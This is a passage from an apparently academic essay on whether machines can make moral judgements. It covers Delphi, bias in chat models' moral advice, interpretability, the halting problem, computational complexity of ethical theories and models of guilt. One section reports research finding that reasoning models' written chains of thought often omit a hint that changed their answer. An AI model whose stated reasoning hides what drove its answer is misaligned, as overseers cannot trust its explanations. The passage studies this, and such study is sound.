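| | Did she promise it? | Must people keep such promises? | Must she keep the seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's answers are consistent, the majority answers contradict one another. A model that learned the majority answer to every question would answer that Joan promised the seat, that such promises bind, and that this one doesn't. Talat and colleagues object to averaging for a more general reason, which is that people form their ethical views through debate and dissent, and an average taken at one moment leaves out the process that would have changed those views.

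Talat and colleagues also accuse Jiang and colleagues of treating a description as a prescription. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right. But its outputs to users, such as "It's wrong" or "you shouldn't", were moral judgements. Talat and colleagues think that a system which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This seems right about Delphi, but much of the objection might not apply if the same network printed "about 60% of the annotators would call this wrong", which describes a population, as a survey does. That output would support the verdict claim for that population without advising anyone.

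### Changing the words and changing the facts

People now put moral questions to general-purpose language models that were not built for ethics. High agreement with human verdicts is weak evidence that such a model has moral judgement, because the model may be relying on cues that happen to accompany the right answer. Editing the questions helps to check for this. The verdict should change when an edit alters a morally relevant fact, but not when it alters only the wording.

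Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tried the first kind on a classifier trained on Moral Stories, a collection of 12,000 short stories about moral and immoral actions. He made four sets of edited stories, changing three to five words in each story to reverse the correct label. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to as little as 51%, about what random guessing would give. The original score is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a story whose decisive detail was unusual. Large chat models may handle such edits better than this specialised classifier did.

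Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested chat models with the second kind of edit in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025). In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did. In a second study, they reworded the questions so that the same decision sometimes required the answer "yes" and sometimes "no". Most of the models tended to answer "no" whichever decision that implied, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. The models showed the same biases on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

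Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the bias. This suggests that developers could remove it. Because of the bias, a model in 2025 could give a thoughtful answer to a dilemma, then the opposite answer when "not" was added to the question. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

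### Whether the stated reasons matter

Unlike Guarini's network, a language model can produce an explanation of its verdict in fluent prose, as Moor's test requires. But the reasons in that explanation may have no influence on the verdict.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to measure this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so the written reasoning of both models usually left out something that had affected the answer.

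The questions tested knowledge rather than ethics, but the method would also work for moral questions. If a model's answer is that Joan should stand because the woman's bags are heavy, a researcher can change the scenario so that the bags are empty and ask again. If the verdict stays the same but the explanation changes to the woman's age, the bags probably didn't produce the verdict. This test isn't conclusive, because either reason might be enough on its own, so the researcher would also have to remove both at once.

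If Haidt was right about moral dumbfounding, people aren't much better at explaining their moral judgements. A model whose explanations were partly invented could therefore resemble people in this respect. That would be a reason to distrust its explanations, but not to say that it lacks a human way of judging.

### Looking inside

Researchers can read and change a neural network's internal numbers, so they don't have to rely on its output alone. Goel, Das and Chopra made this easier in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* by building a very small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with only two layers. They trained it on data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The inputs encode who is affected, how many of them there are, and which outcome they belong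 to.

The network predicts 77% of the choices. Guessing would get about half, and no model could get all of them right because people disagree about these dilemmas. Goel and colleagues used several techniques to trace how the network reaches its answers, and found that particular biases arise at distinct stages of the computation. Guarini could say less about his network, because he inferred the roles of its two sets of weights from where the cases ended up. But the model that Goel and colleagues studied, like the SEP-nets for queue-jumping, starts from features that its designers selected rather than from sentences.

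In a full-sized language model, researchers can look for a direction in the internal space that corresponds to a moral or normative difference. One way is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and subtract the average internal values for one side from those for the other, which gives a vector *v*. Finding *v* shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, they add a multiple of *v* while the model is running,

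*h′ = h + αv*,

and see whether the output changes. A pilot study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, altered only the individual neurons that differed most between contrasting prompts. A positive *α* shifted the model's normative output and a negative one reversed the shift. The researchers also checked for side effects by comparing the model's outputs on neutral prompts with and without the change.

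This is better evidence about how the model reaches its answers than agreement with human verdicts is, because it identifies something inside the model that affects them. But it doesn't show whether the neurons respond to wrongdoing or only make words such as "wrong" more likely, because either would produce the same shift.

### The Kantian argument about transformers

Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that transformers already have something that functions as practical judgement. Niccum (2025) reports on her article, *Kantian deontology for AI*, in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*. In Kant's ethics, a maxim describes what a person proposes to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The person tests the maxim by asking whether they could want everyone to act on it.

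A common complaint about Kant's test of maxims is that it ignores context. For example, "Never break a promise" seems too strict if someone made the promise under threat. Some Kantians reply that people use practical judgement to pick out the morally relevant facts before the test begins, so the maxim to test is about breaking promises made under threat. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers have a functional equivalent of this judgement, because their design makes them sensitive to context.

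Their mechanism for this is called attention. As the network processes the word "promise", it computes a score *sᵢ* for each word it can draw on, and turns the scores into shares:

*aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sₖ)*.

Suppose "duress" scores 2 and three other words score 0. "Duress" then gets 7.39 / 10.39, or 71%, and contributes most to how the network represents the promise. A promise made under duress therefore has a different internal representation from one made freely. Training sets the weights that produce the scores, so nobody has to write a rule for when duress matters.

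Sanwoolu claims that a system could behave as a Kantian agent would, which is a version of the verdict claim that also covers some of the process. Niccum quotes her conceding that the systems are not moral agents and comparing them to children, who can copy honest behaviour before they are fully formed moral agents.

The argument is weakest where it moves from sensitivity to context to sensitivity to the right parts of that context. Attention lets any word affect how the network represents any other, including words that should make no difference. The models that changed their advice when the question changed were also sensitive to context. Practical judgement is supposed to pick out what matters, and whether a given transformer does so depends on its training and has to be tested. The argument still works well as a reply to the charge that a machine can only apply rigid rules.

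Two earlier articles raise deeper objections, though neither is a reply to Sanwoolu. In *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) take phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, to be a power that by definition cannot be turned into a program or a specifiable series of stimuli and responses. They conclude that anyone who believes in phronesis must accept a metaphysics in which some powers do not reduce to regular sequences of events. Someone who rejects that metaphysics can conclude instead that people don't have phronesis in this sense either. Their argument also doesn't rule out a program that matches the wise person's verdicts, which is all that functional equivalence requires.

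Graff's view in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) is closer to McDowell's. He argues that people learn properly from moral examples because they share a form of life, and that artificial agents are therefore unlikely to become fully competent. They might still manage in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. Unlike Groff and Symons's argument, Graff's suggests a prediction: a system that learns from examples should do worst where the right answer depends on things people rarely need to explain to one another.

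### Moral features or moral writing

Guarini's network couldn't have learned anything about how people write, because its training data contained no writing. But it had the symbol grounding problem, because nothing connected its code for "kills" with killing. Its space captures the pattern of Guarini's verdicts over a set of arbitrary codes.

A language model has the opposite problem. Talat and colleagues complain that Delphi models text, when its subject was supposed to be situations and ethics. People usually describe cruel acts in harsh words and kind acts in warm ones, so a system could give mostly correct verdicts by picking up the tone. To separate the two, a researcher has to make the act and the tone vary independently:

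| | Mild wording | Harsh wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful act | He drew on his grandmother's savings without troubling her about it | He robbed his grandmother |
| Harmless act | He took his own umbrella from the stand | He snatched his umbrella and made off with it |

A model will give the same verdict across each row if it has learned the moral features, and down each column if it has learned the tone. Delphi's approval of genocide that makes everybody happy looks like a failure caused by learning the tone.

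The Reddit forum may be more useful than its critics allow. People who post there are usually arguing their own case, so they describe their bad behaviour mildly, and the readers who judge them often recognise this. Training a model on both the posts and the verdicts may teach it to discount the mild wording, but it cannot learn from them what the posters left out.

Tests on a model's internal values could go further. A researcher could find a direction in those values using only bluntly worded stories about theft, then check whether it distinguishes mildly worded accounts of fraud from equally mild accounts of honest business. If it does, and if changing it alters the model's verdicts on those accounts, neither tone nor the vocabulary of theft can explain the result. The model would be representing something that the two kinds of wrong have in common. That would count against the strong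 version of shapelessness only if the model had not learned the pattern from people's moral words, which are common in text written by people.

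## Limits set by undecidability and computational cost

A program that had learned what different kinds of wrong have in common would still have to reach a verdict in time to act, and it could fail for two reasons. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every instance, however long it runs. Others are intractable, which means that a procedure exists but takes too many steps to finish in a practical amount of time. Philosophers have used both limits to argue that machines cannot be moral, or cannot be perfectly moral.

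### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is to determine whether a program, given a certain input, will eventually stop or run forever. Many cases are easy. A program that prints "offer the seat" and ends will stop, and one that keeps returning to its first line won't. But Turing's work of 1936 showed that no single procedure gets every case right. The proof assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

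1. Suppose that a program *H* takes any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. Given a program *P*, *D* uses *H* to find out what *P* does when its input is its own text. If *H* prints "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops.
3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* prints "stops", *D* runs forever, and if *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

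Particular cases can still be solved, and programmers often prove that a certain program will stop. For one program with one input, a trivial procedure always gives the right answer, because either "print 'stops'" or "print 'runs forever'" is correct, although nobody may know which.

### A drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that the halting problem prevents machines from reasoning morally as people do. His argument concerns explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense, that have inferred their principles from data. He frames moral problems as determining whether an action *x* has a moral property *P*, such as being permissible. He also requires *x* to be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments, following the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, who define moral reasoning as checking for such consistency.

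In his example, a military drone is flying towards a base to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned three commitments: destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The program has already approved the strike when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields. It must now work out whether to strike or abort. Until it has an answer, the drone continues with the last approved action, so if the computation never ends, the drone will kill the civilians without having worked out whether to strike.

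Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. His argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, within the time available.
2. To guarantee that the drone will do so, a checking machine would have to predict whether its program will finish.
3. The halting problem rules out such a checking machine.
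4. So the drone is not a moral agent.

He accepts that the drone may reach many decisions, and his objection is only that nobody can be certain of this beforehand.

The third step doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, and this checker has to work only for the drone. Some individual programs do have behaviour that no procedure can predict for every input. Passamonti would need to show that the drone's program is one of them. He relies on the fact that nobody can understand what a trained system has learned, but that doesn't make it hard to predict when the system will finish. Guarini's network performs the same number of multiplications for each phrase, so anyone can work out in advance when it will finish without knowing what its answer will be.

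The argument would be stronger if the drone had to check its commitments for consistency in first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". A program searching for a contradiction between those commitments and the strike will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and no procedure can settle all such cases. However, the drone's problem concerns one base and a limited number of people and aircraft, and a program can check every possibility when the list of objects is finite and fixed.

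A deadline also solves the problem:

```
run the moral program for at most two seconds
if it has given an answer, act on it
otherwise, abort the mission
```

A program that aborts the strike when time runs out always finishes. The civilians in Passamonti's story die only because "strike" is the default, and a programmer can choose another one. Aborting at the time limit can still be a moral decision, though Passamonti might disagree. An officer who follows a standing order to hold fire when in doubt is still a moral agent, and somebody had moral reasons for issuing the order.

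Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on as before. He gives no evidence for this, and people sometimes freeze or are still thinking when it is too late. The halting problem applies to people as much as to drones if human deliberation is computable. The claim that human deliberation isn't computable needs a separate argument, because the halting problem gives no reason to believe it.

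A more basic objection, which seems decisive, is that nothing in the argument depends on *P* being a moral property. If *P* were "is a good chess move", the same steps would show that no machine can properly play chess.

Undecidability limits how well people can inspect machines. A theorem by the logician Henry Rice shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever give a certain output, such as a recommendation to attack civilians. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a program will never give that output has to make the program simple enough to prove this, or restrict its outputs.

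Real computers have finite memories. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it works on a fixed input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. In principle, one could therefore always find out whether it stops by running it for that long. But with just 300 bits, 2ⁿ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the practical limit is computing time.

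### Counting steps

Passamonti says that Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, reached the same conclusion as he did, with more mathematics. However, Stenseke is mostly concerned with how much computation problems require, and many of the problems he calls intractable are decidable.

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps in a procedure grows with the size of its input in the worst case. Suppose Ruth is planning how to look after her father, who lives alone. Each week she can visit him, phone him or do neither. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans for ten weeks and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for twenty. A computer that evaluates a thousand plans a second would take about a minute to evaluate all the plans for ten weeks and about forty days for twenty. A computer ten times faster could plan only two more weeks in the same time.

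Ruth doesn't always need to compare whole plans. If the value of each week depended only on what she did that week, she could choose the best option for each of the twenty weeks separately, which takes 60 evaluations. But a visit may be worth more if she stayed away the week before. If each week's value depends only on her choices in that week and the previous one, a program can work forwards from the first week and find the best plan in 174 evaluations, three for the first week and nine for each of the others. It may have to examine all 3.5 billion plans only if her choice in any week can change the value of any other week. This should worry holists about reasons, who expect such interactions almost everywhere.

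Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n²* or *n³*. They group problems into classes:

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a tractable number of steps | Does any single action have an outcome worth at least 10, if the outcomes are known? |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proof of "yes" in a tractable number of steps | Can some of these gifts use up a charity's budget exactly? |
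| PSPACE | Yes-or-no problems that need only a tractable amount of memory, but may need a vast number of steps | Is there a good enough plan for a fixed number of steps when the planner sees only part of the situation? |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way for PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, there is no tractable way to solve NP-hard problems exactly.

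### Consequences, duties and virtues

Stenseke considers the problems that each main family of moral theory would require an agent to solve, and how much computation it would take to solve them exactly.

The analysis starts with consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and at first assumes that the agent can look up the value of any outcome in one step. Finding the best of *n* single actions then takes about *n* steps. If the agent can combine actions, and the value of a combination isn't just the sum of its actions' values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to compare. If the order matters too, the number grows as fast as *n* factorial. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans, but ten give 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans.

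An agent that cannot look up outcomes has to predict them. Stenseke models a runaway trolley with a causal network in which a public holiday and rain affect how many operators are at work and how stressed they are, which in turn affect whether a trolley runs away. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. The calculation is easy if the causes form a simple chain, much as Ruth can plan easily when each week affects only the next, but there is no guarantee that causes in the world are arranged so simply.

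Finding the best plan for a situation that the agent can only partly observe is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is fixed, and undecidable if there is no last step. So consequentialism can lead to an undecidable problem, but only for an agent who wants the best plan for an unlimited future.

Consequentialists can reply that these results don't affect their theory. As Stenseke notes, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick treated the best outcome as the standard for right action, and did not say that people should calculate it every time. This reply defends the theory well, but anyone programming a consequentialist machine still has to give it a way to decide what to do.

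Following moral rules seems to take less computation than weighing consequences. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues in which checking whether a plan was permissible took a number of steps proportional to the plan's length under a duty-based principle, but was PSPACE-complete under a utilitarian one. He thinks such comparisons can mislead, because following the rule "in situation X, do Y" takes a single step only if the agent can already recognise X, which involves the symbol grounding problem, and if Y is right in every instance of X.

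The Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, can be harder to apply for lack of knowledge than for lack of computing power. If Ruth checks *n* actions against *p* preferences of her own, she needs about *n × p* steps. But as Kant pointed out, a judge who followed this version would never send anyone to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to go there. If Ruth considers everyone else's preferences instead, the number of steps is *n × p × m*, where *m* is the number of other people. For two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, that is 80 billion steps, which a computer can manage, so the main obstacle is finding out what all those people prefer.

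Some duty-based theories also require rules that everyone could accept. One way to model this is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If people coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium, but finding the best one is still NP-hard for most kinds of large game.

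Checking whether a formula is valid in a deontic logic that uses possible worlds is often PSPACE-complete, and some deontic logics build on an undecidable logic of what agents bring about. Governatori and colleagues have developed a tractable logic with defeasible rules, but it can apply obligation and permission only to simple statements and their negations. A program that uses a faster logic may therefore be unable to express distinctions that its moral reasoning needs.

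For virtue ethics, Stenseke considers how much an agent needs to learn, because virtue develops through experience. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning gives a number of examples that is enough to choose among *N* candidate rules, provided that one of them is right:

*n = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)*

Here *ε* is the share of cases the learner may get wrong, and *δ* is the probability of doing worse than that. Suppose we want a 95% chance that at least 90% of verdicts are right, so *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05. The world with ten yes-or-no features had 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of verdicts. If the learner has to consider all of them, the formula gives 7,128 examples, although there are only 1,024 situations. If the learner considers only a million sets, 169 examples are enough.

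The difficulty is choosing the million. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's observation that the builders of a learning machine must decide beforehand which things it will treat as similar. In people, the shared sense of similarity that McDowell described would determine this.

Even with enough examples, finding the best rule can be hard. If some set of fixed weights fits all the verdicts, a tractable procedure will find weights that fit. If the verdicts contain mistakes, as people's do, finding the weights that fit best is NP-hard. But Stenseke admits that such results may have limited practical relevance, since neural networks often learn much better than current theory can explain.

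He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if a perfect machine has to find the exact best answer to every problem that could arise under a theory. But the conclusion is modest, because the results describe the worst case and many real decisions involve only a few options. An approximate answer may also be good enough, although even that is sometimes NP-hard to find, and how far from the best answer is acceptable is itself a moral question.

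### Breadth, depth and regret

An agent who can't consider everything has to choose what to leave out. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault offer a way to measure how much is lost through such choices. They represent a situation as a graph. Each node is someone or something that matters morally, and an edge connects two nodes if one directly affects the other. The breadth of an agent's representation is the total number of nodes and edges. Its depth is how many steps into the future the agent follows.

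Let *U(s(t))* be the total welfare at time *t*. The moral value of a course of action is

*M = U(s(0)) + γ U(s(1)) + γ² U(s(2)) + ...*,

where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1 and makes later welfare count for less. Moral regret is the value of the best possible course of action minus the value of the one that the agent chooses. An agent with a limited representation can therefore have the right values and still choose badly.

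Their worked case is a small online community consisting of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two pairs. There are five people and six connections, so the full graph has a breadth of 11. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction immediately makes a person less polarised but also causes resentment, which fades slowly and spreads along the connections. With numbers that Kanwal, Tran and Mineault chose for illustration, the two options have these values, where higher is better:

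| Steps followed | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector too, because this quickly stops the extremists' influence from spreading. The connector's resentment later reaches everyone, so this choice has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead avoids the mistake.

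Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator classes the connector with the extremists as "troublemakers", the framework requires treating all three the same way. This rules out the best option, however far ahead the moderator looks.

With limited resources, more breadth means less depth. In a simple version of the cost formula, an agent with breadth *b* and depth *H* uses *b × (1 + H)* units of effort. With 121 units, the moderator can follow the full community for ten steps, or a graph twice as broad for only four.

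This formula leaves out the effort of searching through alternative plans, which was by far the greatest effort in Ruth's case. The framework also assumes that something has already chosen the breadth and depth to suit the situation, and it doesn't count the effort of choosing them. The moderator can't know that the connector deserves separate treatment without first noticing what makes it different, so the relevance problem remains.

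The framework does better at explaining why different moral theories can be useful. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault treat these theories as ways of saving effort, though they describe the mappings as schematic. Utilitarians consider many people but follow the consequences only moderately far. Virtue ethics, on their interpretation, has a depth of zero, because the agent responds from learned habits without looking ahead. Duties exclude some plans before the search begins. If Ruth has a rule to contact her father every week, she has two options a week instead of three, and the number of plans for twenty weeks falls from 3.5 billion to about a million.

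### What the regret measure assumes

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault say they aren't defending any particular ethical theory. But they measure every strategy's regret by a discounted sum of welfare, which many philosophers would reject as the measure of moral value. A Kantian thinks that Ruth should keep a promise to her father because she made it, not because a rule about promises is a way to find high-welfare plans with little computation. By the welfare measure, however, her regret is zero if she secretly breaks the promise and nobody is worse off.

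Many utilitarians would object to the discounting. Sidgwick denied that happiness matters less merely because it comes later. If *γ* is 0.9, a harm fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% as much as the same harm now. Discounting also makes it safer to ignore the distant future, because events there can hardly change the total. Without discounting, an agent who looks only ten steps ahead could miss nearly everything that matters.

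The measure also has trouble with Murdoch's example. M's change of view did not affect how she treated D, so the moral value of her actions may be the same before and after. A different standard could replace the welfare sum while keeping the idea of regret, but it would include M's change of view only if it applied to how she sees D as well as to what she does.

### Why a model of people needs shortcuts

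Exact calculation is also infeasible for people. If Ruth wanted to plan a whole year and could consider a billion plans a second, comparing all 3⁵² plans would take about 200 million years. A faithful model of human moral thought must therefore include the shortcuts that people use, such as following rules, treating similar people alike and not looking very far ahead. A model that always found the best plan would not support the process claim, and it would not match people's verdicts wherever their shortcuts lead to a different answer.

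Experiments by Greene and colleagues, which Stenseke describes, give some evidence that people use such shortcuts. An extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements. This suggests that the other judgements require less deliberate effort, although it doesn't show how people reach them. We can't infer this from the problem's intractability either, because many different shortcuts would make the problem manageable. The resource-rational models propose one way people might choose among these shortcuts.

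Limits on memory may make people behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds there will be, they will betray each other in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players can sustain cooperation if their memories are too small to count the rounds. A model that gives such players unlimited memory would predict betrayal from the start, so it could miss cooperation that real players achieve.

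A shortcut that has worked well can fail in new circumstances, and people who rely on it may never find out that another would have been better. An engineer who wants to predict people's verdicts has to copy their shortcuts, along with the mistakes they produce. The Andersons, who want machines to judge better than people do, can look for better shortcuts, but their machines will still need shortcuts of some kind.

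## Feeling, motivation and what moral experience is like

Feelings may be among the shortcuts that let people reach a verdict in time. When Joan sees the woman with the bags, a twinge of unease can alert her that something matters here before she has compared any options, and it may also push her to stand up. The unease also has a phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like for Joan to feel it. A program could contain a state that carries the same information and has the same influence on action, but whether running the program felt like anything would still be an open question.

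### The felt demand

Maurice Mandelbaum gave the classic description of the felt demand in *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). He distinguished direct moral judgements, which people make when they face a choice themselves, from removed ones, which they make about other people's actions or their own past. Someone making a direct judgement feels a demand directed at her, which seems to come from the situation rather than from her own wishes. Mandelbaum thought this demand rests on a sense that an action fits the situation, as offering a seat does when a passenger is struggling. When John agrees over dinner that a healthy passenger should stand, he makes a removed judgement. He may have the same sense of what is fitting, but he doesn't feel a demand to act.

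Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who returned to Mandelbaum's account in the 2000s, accept much of this description but deny that it favours moral realism. In their view, a demand can seem to Joan to come from outside her even if nothing in her experience implies that objective moral facts exist, or that they don't. If they are right, an engineer can model the felt demand without first deciding whether there are such facts.

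The structure that Mandelbaum describes is easy to write down:

```
demand
  from:      the woman's discomfort
  on:        Joan
  to do:     offer the seat
  strength:  0.7
  ends if Joan would rather ignore it:  no
```

The last line distinguishes the demand from an ordinary wish. If Joan stops wanting coffee, she no longer has a reason to buy any, but losing interest in the woman would not release her from the demand. A program could use this record to guide its choices, but the record could also be written on paper, like the table of Joan's verdicts, so the structure of the demand is not enough to make it felt.

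Philosophers also dispute whether moral experiences share any distinctive character. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that they don't, because judgements about harm, impurity, authority and fairness feel different from one another. He thinks that "a felt demand based on what is fitting" is either too narrow to cover them all or too broad to pick out morality. It might be too broad because a chess player can also feel that a position calls for a knight move. Michael Gill added that people's moral experiences may vary, and that their moral theories may affect how they experience morality. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, there is no single moral feeling for a computer to have or lack, and the experience claim could be true of some kinds of moral experience but not others.

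### Guilt as an appraisal

Psychologists have a more detailed account of what feelings register. According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, including whether it harms or helps someone, who is to blame and how much control anyone had over it. Programmers have widely used the appraisal theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, which distinguishes 22 types of emotion. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella later built EMA, a computer model that updates its appraisals as events unfold and selects a way of coping with them.

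A much simplified scheme might include these four emotions:

| Event | Who is to blame? | Could they have avoided it? | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person comes to harm | Oneself | Yes | Guilt |
| Another person comes to harm | Nobody | No | Pity |
| One comes to harm oneself | Another person | Yes | Anger |
| Another person benefits | Nobody | No | Gladness for them |

To encode guilt, a programmer could give harm, blame and control each a score from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

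*guilt = harm × blame × control*

Suppose Joan stays seated out of laziness. The woman's discomfort gets 0.6 for harm. Joan gets 0.8 for blame, and 1 for control because she could easily have stood. Joan's guilt is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. If she stays seated because her knee is badly injured, blame might fall to 0.1 and control to 0.5, which lowers her guilt to 0.03. The harm is still 0.6, so the program can record the woman's discomfort while assigning Joan almost no guilt. The defeasible rules could not keep this distinction between violating a duty and having it defeated, because they withdraw the duty whenever there is an excuse.

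To model guilt rather than just label it, the score also has to affect what the program does. A program could respond to high guilt by apologizing, returning to the event when a similar one occurs, and lowering the value of acts like the one that caused it. Expecting to feel guilty can also change a person's decision. In the example based on Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, Joan offered a stranger her seat 45% of the time. If the program subtracts half of her expected guilt from the utility of staying seated, that utility falls from 0 to −0.24, and she offers the seat about 57% of the time.

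The formula fails in some familiar cases. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Blame and control are both zero, so the formula assigns him no guilt, but he will feel something that no bystander feels, and people would think less of him if he didn't. A programmer could fix this case by adding a term for having caused the harm, regardless of fault, but other kinds of guilt, such as survivor's guilt, would need further terms.

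The appraisals also contain moral judgements, like the scores that doctors enter into MedEthEx. A program that calculates guilt from a figure for blame starts from a judgement about who did wrong. In people the order may be reversed. Joan's unease may come first and alert her to the woman. A neural network could learn to go straight from an image to an appraisal, and its version of unease could then guide its attention. So neither the information in a feeling nor its influence on action seems impossible to represent, although nobody has shown that people compute their feelings from separate scores.

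### Evidence from psychopathy

In people, the information in a feeling is hard to separate from its power to motivate. One way to try is to study psychopaths, who show little guilt or sympathy. If they can't tell moral wrongs from other offences, people may need such feelings to recognise what is wrong. If they can tell the difference but don't care, people may need these feelings only for motivation.

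The standard test of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, who found that even young children do. Most children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it.

In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to 20 men in British secure hospitals, ten with high scores on a checklist for psychopathy and ten with low scores. They heard short stories about children. Four involved moral offences, such as hitting another child, and four involved conventional ones, such as talking in class. For each story, Blair asked whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. The men with low scores distinguished the two kinds of offence. The psychopaths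 did not, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral offences as conventional, but they treated conventional offences as moral, saying that these would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. He suggested that they may have wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed, an obvious motive for anyone hoping to be released.

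Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in 2012. They tested 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy and compared them with people outside prison. Participants had to say which of 16 acts would be wrong even if no rule, convention or law forbade them. They knew that the right answer was yes for eight of the acts, so anyone who condemned everything would get half the answers wrong. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

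The second study is more convincing because it was much larger and its design addressed the explanation Blair had proposed. But telling participants how many acts belong in each group invites them to work out what other people think, which someone could do without any moral convictions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes psychopaths as able to report what others consider right and wrong while having no conviction about it themselves.

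The experiment therefore can't settle the dispute between externalists and internalists over whether psychopaths make real moral judgements. But it modestly supports the verdict claim, because people with weak moral emotions gave the usual verdicts about as well as other prisoners. It provides little evidence about a being with no feelings at all, because psychopaths do have experiences. Véliz also cites evidence that more callous people tend to tolerate more pain, and suggests that being less sensitive to their own pain may make them less sensitive to other people's.

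### Functionalism and what it may leave out

Functionalists think a mental state is whatever does a certain job, just as a mousetrap is anything that catches mice. Guilt, for example, might be the state that normally results from believing one has wronged somebody, and that leads people to dwell on what they did, want to make amends and avoid doing it again. This definition mentions causes, effects and links to other mental states, but not neurons. If functionalists are right about experience too, a computation that matched Joan's process in enough detail would also have her experience, so the process claim would imply the experience claim. The table of Joan's ten thousand verdicts would still have no experience, because it has no internal states that do these jobs.

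The main objection is that a complete description of what a state does may leave out what it is like. David Chalmers presented it using philosophical zombies, which are physically and functionally identical to people but have no experiences. Joan's zombie twin would blush, apologise and say that she felt terrible, but there would be nothing it was like to be her. The argument runs:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the idea of them contains no contradiction.
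2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, experience is something more than physical structure and function.

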